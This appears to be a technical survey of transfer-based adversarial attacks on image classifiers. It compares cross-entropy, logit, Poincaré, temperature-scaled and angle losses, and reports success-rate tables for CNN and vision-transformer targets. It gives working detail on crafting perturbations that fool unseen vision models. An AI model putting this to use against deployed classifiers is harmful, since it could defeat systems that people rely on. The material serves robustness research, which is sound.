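# Transfer attacks compared by loss function: logit, margin and feature objectives against vision transformers

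## What a transfer attack is and what its loss function does

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. The standard method uses the network's gradients, which show whether slightly raising each pixel value would raise or lower some quantity computed from the network's output. An attacker who has no copy of the network cannot compute these gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the alteration on a different network that they do have, then submits the altered image to the target network. Unlike other attacks on closed networks, which send many queries and use the scores or labels returned, a transfer attack needs no queries to work out the alteration.

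Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute transfer to decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where a network's predicted label changes. Different networks learn similar boundaries around a given image, so a change to the image that crosses one network's boundary often crosses another's too. But the boundaries are not identical, and how often the change transfers depends heavily on how the attacker chose it.

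The network that supplies the gradients is the surrogate model. The unseen network is the target model, or "victim" in some papers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, called the target class. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, so the targeted goal is much narrower.

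The white-box success rate is the share of perturbed images that fool the surrogate model, and the transfer success rate is the share that fool the target model. Papers do not all compute the transfer rate the same way. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" as the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, divides by all the images. The two figures nearly agree when an attack almost always fools its surrogate, but can differ a good deal when it does not. Images that the target model gets wrong before perturbation also inflate an untargeted rate unless the experimenters exclude them. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples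 with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) excluded such images by using only those that every network in its test classified correctly.

### The optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, y for its true label, f for the surrogate model and L for a loss function, a number that measures how far the output is from some desired output. The untargeted attacker looks for an image x′ that solves

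$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint means that no colour value may change by more than ε. The usual limit is 16/255, so each red, green or blue value may go up or down by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker can adjust all of them. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss computed for the target class t.

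The usual solver takes small steps:

$$x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big( x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}( \nabla_{x} L(f(x'_k), y) ) \big).$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its sign, moves every colour value by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any total change larger than ε. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). The earlier FGSM takes one step of size ε. Wang and colleagues use steps of 1.6/255, ten for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Ten steps add up to exactly 16/255, which is their ε, so in an untargeted attack a colour value reaches the limit only if its gradient never changes sign.

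Most attacks in this literature add momentum, input transformations, or both. Momentum, which Dong and colleagues introduced to these attacks, adds a running sum of earlier gradients to each new one, which steadies the direction of movement. Xie and colleagues' version of input transformations randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros before some gradient computations, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image.

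I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so multiplying the loss by ten produces the same image, apart from rounding. The loss function can therefore affect the result only by determining which colour values go up and which go down.

### Where each objective acts

An image classifier turns the image into a series of hidden features, the activations of its successive layers, and the last layer turns these into one score per class. The scores are the logits, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and they can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

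$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. It is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls toward zero. Suppose a network with three classes gives logits of 5, 3 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and if the first class is the true one, the cross-entropy is about 0.13. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A loss computed on the raw logits can change under such a shift.

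The objectives that researchers have compared act at different points on this path.

| Objective | Point on the path | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-level | Hidden layers | Moves the activations away from those of the clean image, or towards those typical of the target class |
| Logit loss (targeted) | Logits | Minimises $-z_t$ |
| Carlini-Wagner loss (untargeted) | Logits | Maximises the highest other logit minus $z_y$ |
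| Cross-entropy | Probabilities | Maximises $-\log p_y$, or minimises $-\log p_t$ |
| Ensemble | Several models at once | Applies a loss to the combined outputs of the models |

For objectives that use class scores, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits, and the loss function sets the weights. The logit loss puts a weight of −1 on the target class and 0 on the others. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) notes that this weight stays constant throughout the attack. The Carlini-Wagner loss puts −1 on the true class and +1 on the highest-scoring wrong class. Untargeted cross-entropy puts $-(1-p_y)$ on the true class and $p_i$ on every wrong class i, so its weights change with the probabilities.

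In the three-class example, those cross-entropy weights are −0.124, +0.118 and +0.006. They are nearly proportional to the Carlini-Wagner weights of −1, +1 and 0 because one incorrect class has nearly all the remaining probability, and the sign update mostly discards the difference in scale. With 1,000 classes and the remaining probability spread over dozens of them, the two losses can produce quite different updates.

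Feature-level objectives also require choosing a layer, which generally has no exact counterpart in the target model. Logits correspond across models because every ImageNet classifier ends in the same 1,000 classes. This also makes it easy to combine several surrogates into an ensemble, which Dong and colleagues describe doing by averaging the surrogates' logits, probabilities or losses.

In work on transfer attacks, the *surrogate loss* is the loss that the attacker computes on the surrogate model. The phrase has an unrelated meaning in statistical learning theory, where it refers to a convex function, such as the hinge loss, that replaces the classification error during training because the error itself is hard to minimise.

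### How the networks process an image

ResNet-50, the most common surrogate, is a convolutional neural network (CNN). A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and computes the same local pattern-match at every position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. Most of the spatial filters cover 3 × 3 positions, and the grid of features shrinks in stages from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 while the number of features at each position grows. The network combines information from distant parts of the image only gradually, over many layers. Shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. Finally, the network averages over all positions and passes the result to a layer with 1,000 outputs.

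The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token, and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, where each one produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens and mixes their values into that token, giving more weight to closer matches. Any patch can therefore draw on any other from the first layer onwards. An extra class token, which corresponds to no patch, passes through the same layers, and the classifier uses its final state. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that the design contains little knowledge of images. A CNN has locality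 built into every layer, whereas ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restores some of that structure. The model starts from patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and each token attends only within its own window of 7 × 7 tokens. Every second layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that information can pass between them. Between stages, Swin merges neighbouring tokens in groups of four, which shrinks the grid from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 by the final stage, as in ResNet-50. It averages over the final grid instead of using a class token.

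Some models are hybrids of the two kinds. Visformer (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses convolution in its early, high-resolution stage and self-attention in the last two, again with averaging at the end. (PiT, another model in the benchmark, is a ViT with two pooling layers that shrink its grid of tokens.) Chen and colleagues arrived at their design by converting a ViT-style model into ResNet-50 in eight steps. Besides replacing self-attention, these steps included changes to the class token, the large patches, the division into stages, the type of normalisation and the position codes. Comparing an attack's success on a CNN with its success on ViT therefore means varying all of these at once, and usually the training recipe as well.

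### Why success on the surrogate says little

Wang and colleagues ran plain I-FGSM with cross-entropy on ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on other networks. The images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older CNN, 36.5% of the time and Inception-v3, another CNN, 17.7% of the time. The rates were 15.7% for Swin, 14.4% for Visformer, 11.7% for PiT and 7.5% for ViT.

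A weaker attack did better. Single-step FGSM, under the same limit of 16/255, fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images, yet it beat the iterative attack on every one of those other networks, ViT included (11.9%). Xie and colleagues had seen the same reversal in 2018 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a limit of 15 instead of 16. Their results also separate the effect of the two refinements:

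| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Iterative, input transformations | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| Iterative, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| Iterative, both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

Four of these attacks have the same white-box success rate, but their transfer success rates on Inception-v4 range from 14.8% to 63.9%. White-box success rates near the maximum are no use for ranking attacks.

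This problem is commonly called overfitting to the surrogate. Dong and colleagues compare making a perturbation to training a model, where the surrogate is like the training data and transfer is like performance on unseen data. On this view, plain I-FGSM adjusts about 150,000 numbers with a training set of one network, so it easily finds small regions of misclassification that other networks do not share. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. As they raised the number of iterations from one to ten, the transfer of plain I-FGSM from Inception-v3 gradually fell, while that of the version with momentum held up.

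A simpler explanation, which Dong and colleagues mention, is that steadier steps produce a larger overall perturbation because fewer of them cancel out, and a larger perturbation may transfer better. The same applies to the single-step attack, which pushes almost every colour value to the limit in one step. Both explanations may be partly right, and the iteration counts alone do not distinguish between them.

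The loss function still matters after the surrogate misclassifies the image, because I-FGSM runs for its full number of steps regardless. With untargeted cross-entropy, the later steps keep lowering the logit of the true class and raising the logits of the wrong classes to which ResNet-50 then assigns the highest probabilities. ViT may assign its highest probabilities to different wrong classes.

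## Cross-entropy against the plain logit loss in targeted attacks

Early targeted attacks minimised cross-entropy for the target class, usually for 20 steps or fewer, and they transferred badly. Several groups concluded that the attacker had to train extra networks for each target class. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) instead kept the simple attack but ran it for 300 steps and replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which is the negative of the target class's logit. Together, these changes raised targeted success from 26.9% to 72.5% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121, another CNN, as the target model. They say they changed the loss because the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes once the attack has succeeded on the surrogate.

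### How the gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy for a target class t can be written in terms of the logits:

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

To find how the loss responds to the target logit, differentiate with respect to $z_t$. The first term gives −1. The second gives $e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_t$ itself, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1 .$$

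At the start of an attack, the surrogate's probability for the target class, $p_t$, is close to zero, so the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit, $p_t - 1$, is close to −1. This gradient shrinks towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. With the logit loss, the gradient with respect to the target logit is −1 at every step.

*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) works through the case of two classes, the target and one rival. If the target's logit exceeds the rival's by a margin $m$, the rival's probability is $1/(1+e^m)$, which is also the size of the cross-entropy gradient on the target logit. This is about 0.25% at a margin of 6 and about two parts in a billion at a margin of 20.

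They also tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin between the target class and competing classes grew quickly in the first few steps, then levelled off at around 10, after which all the leading logits gradually fell together. Under the logit loss, the target logit and the margin both kept growing.

### The earlier remedy: Poincaré distance and a triplet term

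Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) had already noticed the shrinking gradient in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* and worried about its effect on momentum. If each new gradient is smaller than the last, the running sum of old gradients dominates, so later steps point in much the same direction. They called this "noise curing" and proposed a loss whose gradient grows as the attack nears its goal.

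The loss uses the Poincaré ball, a geometry inside the unit ball in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. Li and colleagues divide the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a point u inside the ball. The target class is a point v just inside the edge, made from a vector with a one for the target class and zeros elsewhere by subtracting a tiny constant from the one. The attack minimises the distance between them:

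$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right) .$$

A second term, the triplet loss, adds a penalty unless the angle between the logits and the target label is smaller than the angle between the logits and the true label by a set amount. This pushes the image away from its original class. Li and colleagues made perturbations in 20 steps on five networks at once and tested them on a sixth. Average targeted success rose from 29.1% with cross-entropy to 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with the Poincaré distance and triplet loss together.

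In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, the combined loss was ahead of cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% to 51.6%) but behind it after 100 (84.4% to 87.7%). With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the combined loss stayed ahead but gained almost nothing after step 100. Weng and colleagues found that the margin also levelled off under this loss, only slightly later than under cross-entropy.

The formulas suggest why, since both terms depend on the logits' proportions, not their overall size. Doubling every logit would double the margin but leave the loss unchanged. The attack can also reduce the loss by shrinking the other 999 logits without raising the target's. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss's poor results on dissimilar ensembles to its growing gradient, which they say makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a sign update,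 whose step size is fixed. In an earlier preprint, they suggested that the settings Li and colleagues chose did not suit the harder test.

### More steps and a different loss

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 attack competition, each with an assigned target class. The limit was 16/255 and the step size 2/255. Every attack combined momentum, random resizing and padding, and a smoothing of the gradient that approximates averaging over shifted copies of the image. These are the targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

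| Target model | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Poincaré and triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Poincaré and triplet | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
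| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3 | Poincaré and triplet | 2.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

Against DenseNet-121, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss at 20 steps raises the targeted success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Running cross-entropy for 300 steps instead of 20 raises it by 15.7 points. Making both changes raises it by 45.6 points, far more than the two gains combined, so most of the benefit of the logit loss appears only in long runs. Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and got nearly the same averages at 300 steps, 42.7% for cross-entropy and 71.8% for the logit loss.

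At 2/255 per step, a colour value can reach the limit in eight steps, so most of a 300-step run goes into revising which values go up and which go down, not into making the perturbation larger. Extra steps do not help by themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer stayed poor with momentum alone or gradient smoothing alone, but improved substantially with random resizing and padding alone. They attribute the improvement to the fresh random transformation at each step, which keeps the gradient from fitting one fixed view of the image. Untargeted attacks converged quickly.

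The benefit also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cross-entropy almost never produced the target class on another model (0.6% at best after 300 steps), while the logit loss reached 11.2% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on DenseNet-121. With Inception-v3, neither loss exceeded 5.3% on any model, and differences there are often one percentage point or less, which is ten images or fewer.

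On ensembles, the logit loss had a clear lead only when the target model had a different architecture from all the surrogates.

### Targets the model considers unlikely

The target class may rank near the top of the model's prediction for the unperturbed image or near the bottom. Zhao and colleagues varied this rank directly when choosing targets.

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
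|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Of the three losses, cross-entropy works best when the target is the runner-up class and worst when the target ranks tenth or lower. For the least likely class, the logit loss succeeds about twice as often as cross-entropy.

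Weng and colleagues reran this test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Their figures for the logit loss agree with the originals to within about half a point, except for the tenth-ranked class, where theirs is about two points higher. Their cross-entropy figures are much lower, at 77.4% for the runner-up and 7.0% for the last class, and cross-entropy no longer beats the logit loss at the top of the ranking. The original figures look more plausible. Weng and colleagues' own result for cross-entropy on the assigned targets was 42.7%, which is close to the original figure for a mid-ranked target (43.1%) and far from their rerun of it (23.7%). In both versions, the logit loss does much better for unlikely targets.

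### Comparison with training a network for each class

The strongest targeted method at the time, known as TTP, trains a generative network for each target class on a large set of images. The trained network then turns any image into a perturbed one. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the logit loss on ten target classes:

| Limit | Surrogate | Target model | TTP | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
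| 16/255 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16/255 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| 16/255 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 16/255 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 8/255 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| 8/255 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

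With one surrogate and the usual limit of 16/255, TTP beats the logit loss by four to six points, although the paper's abstract describes the logit loss as beating the resource-intensive methods. The logit loss is clearly better with several surrogates, and it holds up better under the tighter limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because TTP draws recognisable patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations. The logit attack also needs no training images and took about three seconds per image for all 300 steps.

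A separate experiment used one perturbation per target class, starting from a plain grey image and added to all 1,000 photographs. Each perturbation was made and tested on the same network, so only the images were new. The logit loss again did better than cross-entropy, with success rates of 22.8% against 9.2% on ResNet-50 and 65.9% against 20.1% on VGG-16. So its advantage is not specific to transfer between models.

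### Whether the vanishing gradient is the cause

Later papers, including *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) and *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), repeat the vanishing gradient as the reason to abandon cross-entropy. But a sign update discards the size of the gradient, so the argument works only if the shrinkage also changes some of the signs.

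Write the full cross-entropy gradient with its shrinking part taken out in front:

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = (1-p_t)\Big[ -\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p_i}{1-p_t} \nabla_x z_i \Big] .$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the rival's logit gradient minus the target's, all scaled by $1-p_t$, whether the margin is 6 or 20. This factor shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, but it stays positive, so it doesn't change the gradient's signs. In exact arithmetic and without momentum, a sign-based attack therefore takes the same steps as it would if the gradient did not fade.

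Gradient size can affect an attack through momentum. The standard formula, which Zhao and colleagues also give, divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running sum. If their experiments followed it, a faint gradient counted as much as a strong one. Li and colleagues' printed algorithm adds the raw gradients, and with their setting old gradients never decay. Opposing gradients a hundredth of the size would then need 2,000 steps to cancel twenty early gradients that agree. As written, Li and colleagues' comparison with cross-entropy also changes the treatment of momentum along with the loss.

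Momentum cannot account for the whole difference, though. Zhao and colleagues ran one test without it, in which the perturbation started from random noise and had no size limit. The logit loss still led cross-entropy, by 84.1% to 69.3% on DenseNet-121 and 74.2% to 54.1% on VGG-16. (The Poincaré loss did best on DenseNet-121, at 88.1%.)

**Numerical precision** is another possible explanation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed an extreme case on a classifier of small images. The classifier's logits were so far apart that almost every component of the computed cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, which left a sign update with no direction for those components. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack effective again. That attack was untargeted and white-box. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative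 Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) relates rounding errors to the gap between the top two logits, but that part of its analysis is also about untargeted white-box attacks.

With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The computed gradient on the target logit is then zero, while the rival's tiny probability is still representable, so the attack would keep lowering the rival logit but stop raising the target logit. However, the margins that Weng and colleagues measured under cross-entropy levelled off at around 10, where $1-p_t$ is still hundreds of times larger than the rounding step, so rounding probably didn't cause the levelling off unless the attack ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

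The most convincing candidate explanation for the difference between the two losses is how they weight the classes. Suppose the target has a logit of 15 and two rivals have 8 and 6. After removing the common factor, cross-entropy puts a weight of −1 on the target and +0.88 and +0.12 on the rivals, while the logit loss puts −1 on the target and 0 on the rivals. However confident the surrogate becomes, cross-entropy keeps using part of a fixed budget of pixel changes to push down the classes that the surrogate ranks just below the target.

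Results with the Carlini-Wagner loss in Zhao and colleagues' preprint support this reading. The targeted form of this loss is the highest other logit minus the target logit, so its weights on those two logits stay at +1 and −1. It was still consistently worse than the logit loss, by about 20% on average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and early in the attack it was worse even than cross-entropy. A gradient that does not vanish is therefore not enough to match the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing the other classes is unnecessary and interferes with raising the target logit. The test does not fully isolate the effect of that suppression, because the Carlini-Wagner loss pushes down only one other class at a time, and that class can change from step to step.

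The logit loss ignores the other classes' logits, although a classifier's decision depends on differences between logits. Weng and colleagues observed that long runs with this loss considerably raise other classes' logits along with the target's. The loss also has no lower bound, which makes it awkward to combine with other objectives. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that adding a feature-similarity term helped less with the logit loss, because that term is bounded and the logit keeps growing. Weng and colleagues also tried keeping the softmax and cross-entropy but dividing the logits by a temperature of 5, which gave slightly better results than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

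## Widening the logit margin: temperature, adaptive scaling and angle

The logit loss leaves the other 999 classes out of the objective. Weng and colleagues kept them in, reasoning that other networks' decision boundaries differ somewhat from the surrogate's, so a perturbation is more likely to cross them if it raises the target's logit far above the others on the surrogate. In their 2023 paper, they tested three losses meant to keep this margin growing throughout the attack. Two keep cross-entropy but shrink the logits before softmax, and the third drops softmax and measures an angle.

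### The gradient in terms of class weights

The last layer of a classifier takes a feature vector φ, computed from the image by the earlier layers, and turns it into logits:

$$z_i = W_i^\top \phi + b_i .$$

Here $W_i$ is a vector of learned weights for class i and $b_i$ is a constant. To find which way cross-entropy moves the features, differentiate $-z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to φ. The first term gives $-W_t$ and the second gives $\sum_i p_i W_i$. The probabilities sum to one, so $W_t$ equals $\sum_i p_i W_t$, and the two parts combine:

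$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial \phi} = -\sum_i p_i \,(W_t - W_i) .$$

Descending this gradient moves φ towards the target's weights and away from those of every other class, in proportion to that class's probability. Once the target has nearly all the probability, every other $p_i$ is close to zero, and so is the sum.

Dividing all the logits by a temperature T before softmax gives flatter probabilities $\hat p_i$, and the gradient becomes

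$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \hat p_i \,(W_t - W_i) .$$

Suppose ordinary cross-entropy stalls when the margin reaches some value v. Weng and colleagues argue that dividing the logits by a temperature T delays the stall until the divided margin reaches v, so the actual margin can grow to T times v. In their ResNet-50 plots, the target logit and the margin kept rising at temperatures of 5 and 20 instead of levelling off, which is consistent with this argument.

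But a sign update discards the size of the gradient. Taking the shrinking factor out in front, as before, shows what temperature can still change:

$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1-\hat p_t}{T}\Big[\,W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i W_i\Big], \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The weights $q_i$ determine how the attack divides its downward push among the non-target classes, and they do not depend on the target's logit.

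Take two rivals with logits of 20 and 15, and 997 other classes at 0. At a temperature of 1, the leading rival receives 99.3% of the push. At a temperature of 5, it receives 5.1%, the second rival 1.9%, and the other 997 classes share the remaining 93%. With only one rival, q would be 1 at every temperature, and the sign update would not change at all. (Weng and colleagues built on Zhao and colleagues' code, so the earlier doubt about how momentum treats faint gradients applies here too.)

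### Three calibrations

Weng and colleagues call their methods calibrations. The simplest divides every logit by a **constant temperature**, an idea from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the softened probabilities of a larger one.

The **adaptive margin** replaces the constant with the current gap between the two highest logits:

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}} .$$

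After this division, the top two logits are always exactly 1 apart. The target's probability therefore stays below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, however far its original logit is ahead. In effect, the temperature equals the target's lead before the division, so it rises as the attack widens that lead. Weng and colleagues introduced this version because the best constant temperature varied between surrogates.

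The **angle loss** is the negative cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the target's weights:

$$L_{angle} = -\frac{W_t^\top \phi}{\|W_t\| \, \|\phi\|} .$$

Like the logit loss, the angle loss has no term for the other classes. An attack using the logit loss can raise the target's logit by lengthening φ without turning it, which can raise other classes' logits too. Lengthening φ does not change the cosine, so the angle loss improves only if φ turns towards $W_t$.

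### Why a very high temperature resembles the logit loss

As T grows, the divided logits approach one another and each of the N classes gets a probability of about 1/N. The gradient is then approximately

$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \phi} \approx -\frac{1}{T}\Big[\,W_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_i\Big] .$$

The logit loss has a gradient of $-W_t$. If the class weight vectors sum to about zero, the gradient of temperature-scaled cross-entropy at large $T$ differs from this only by the factor $1/T$, which the sign update removes.

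Weng and colleagues assume that the sum of the $W_i$ is very small, which is plausible after ordinary training. Adding the same vector to every $W_i$ changes no probabilities, so each gradient step on the cross-entropy loss changes the weight vectors by amounts that sum to zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then shrinks whatever sum was there at the start. Strictly, only the average weight vector has to be small compared with $W_t$.

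The test results match the prediction. The tests use Zhao and colleagues' images and attack settings, and each figure is a targeted success rate after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Temperature | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 (plain cross-entropy) | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 36.1% | 1.6% |
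| 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 44.8% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 44.7% | 13.9% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |

At a temperature of 100, cross-entropy performs within about a point of the logit loss on all three surrogates. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, a temperature of 5 or 10 is enough for most of the improvement over plain cross-entropy, and raising it further loses some of that improvement.

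This complicates Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that lowering the other classes' logits only hinders the attack. Lowering almost only the closest competing class's logit is clearly harmful. But mildly lowering the logits of the leading competing classes seems to help from ResNet-50, where a temperature of 5 beats the logit loss by six points, though it doesn't help at all from VGG-16.

### Gains on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121

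With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, all three calibrations beat the logit loss on all three CNN target models, though the differences on Inception-v3 are small.

| Loss on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% |
| Temperature 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 12.2% |
| Adaptive margin | 76.5% | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 65.2% | 11.1% |
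| Temperature 5 with angle | 82.4% | 72.2% | 13.1% |

The angle loss is the fastest, reaching 38.9% on DenseNet-121 after 20 steps, against 31.4% for the logit loss and 33.3% for a constant temperature of 5, though the constant temperature catches up by step 300. Combining the angle loss with the constant temperature gains about five points over either alone. The combination does even better from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, with 61.9% against 43.5% for the logit loss. Adding the adaptive margin to a constant temperature gives no improvement, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the two having very similar gradient directions.

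They also used the new losses to train TTP-style generators. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, generators trained with plain cross-entropy produced the target class 80.2% of the time, averaged over five networks including ResNet-50 itself. TTP's original loss gave 83.1%, cross-entropy with a temperature of 5 gave 92.0%, and the angle loss gave 94.7%.

Untargeted attacks gained much less. From ResNet-50 the adaptive margin added 1.5 to 2.2 points to cross-entropy, depending on the target model.

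### Failures on VGG-16 and unlikely targets

The ranking changes with VGG-16 as the surrogate:

| Loss on VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Logit | 11.6% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Temperature 5 | 6.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Adaptive margin | 12.0% | 14.5% | 1.3% |
| Angle | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 5 with angle | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

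The angle loss is no better than cross-entropy, and the combination that did best on ResNet-50 is far behind the plain logit loss. Only the adaptive margin beats the logit loss, and only by 0.4 to 0.6 points, or about five images. Weng and colleagues do not explain why the angle loss fails. The division of the downward push cannot be the cause, since the angle loss does not directly push down any other class. Perhaps attacks on VGG-16 depend on lengthening the feature vector, which does not change the cosine, but nobody has tested that here.

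Weng and colleagues propose that networks with fewer convolutional layers need a higher constant temperature. Comparing networks within the same family, they found that ResNet-18 did best at 10 and ResNet-50 at 5, while VGG-16 did best at about 50 and VGG-19 at 20. This is weak evidence for a rule about depth, because the difference between 20 and 50 on either VGG network is mostly a point or less. The best value also depends on the target model. For attacks from VGG-19, a temperature of 10 works best against VGG-16 and 20 works best against ResNet-50.

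Another of their experiments suggests that architecture doesn't determine whether the problem occurs. A temperature of 5 had roughly halved success from VGG-16, but it improved success when they repeated the comparison with a stronger input transformation, which projects the image onto rendered three-dimensional objects before each gradient is computed. Average success from VGG-16 over nine target models was then 37.7% with the logit loss, 41.9% with a temperature of 5 and 41.7% with the adaptive margin.

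Unlikely target classes cause trouble for a different calibration. These results are for attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with the target chosen by rank, as in Zhao and colleagues' test:

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 1000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 52.4% |
| Temperature 5 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
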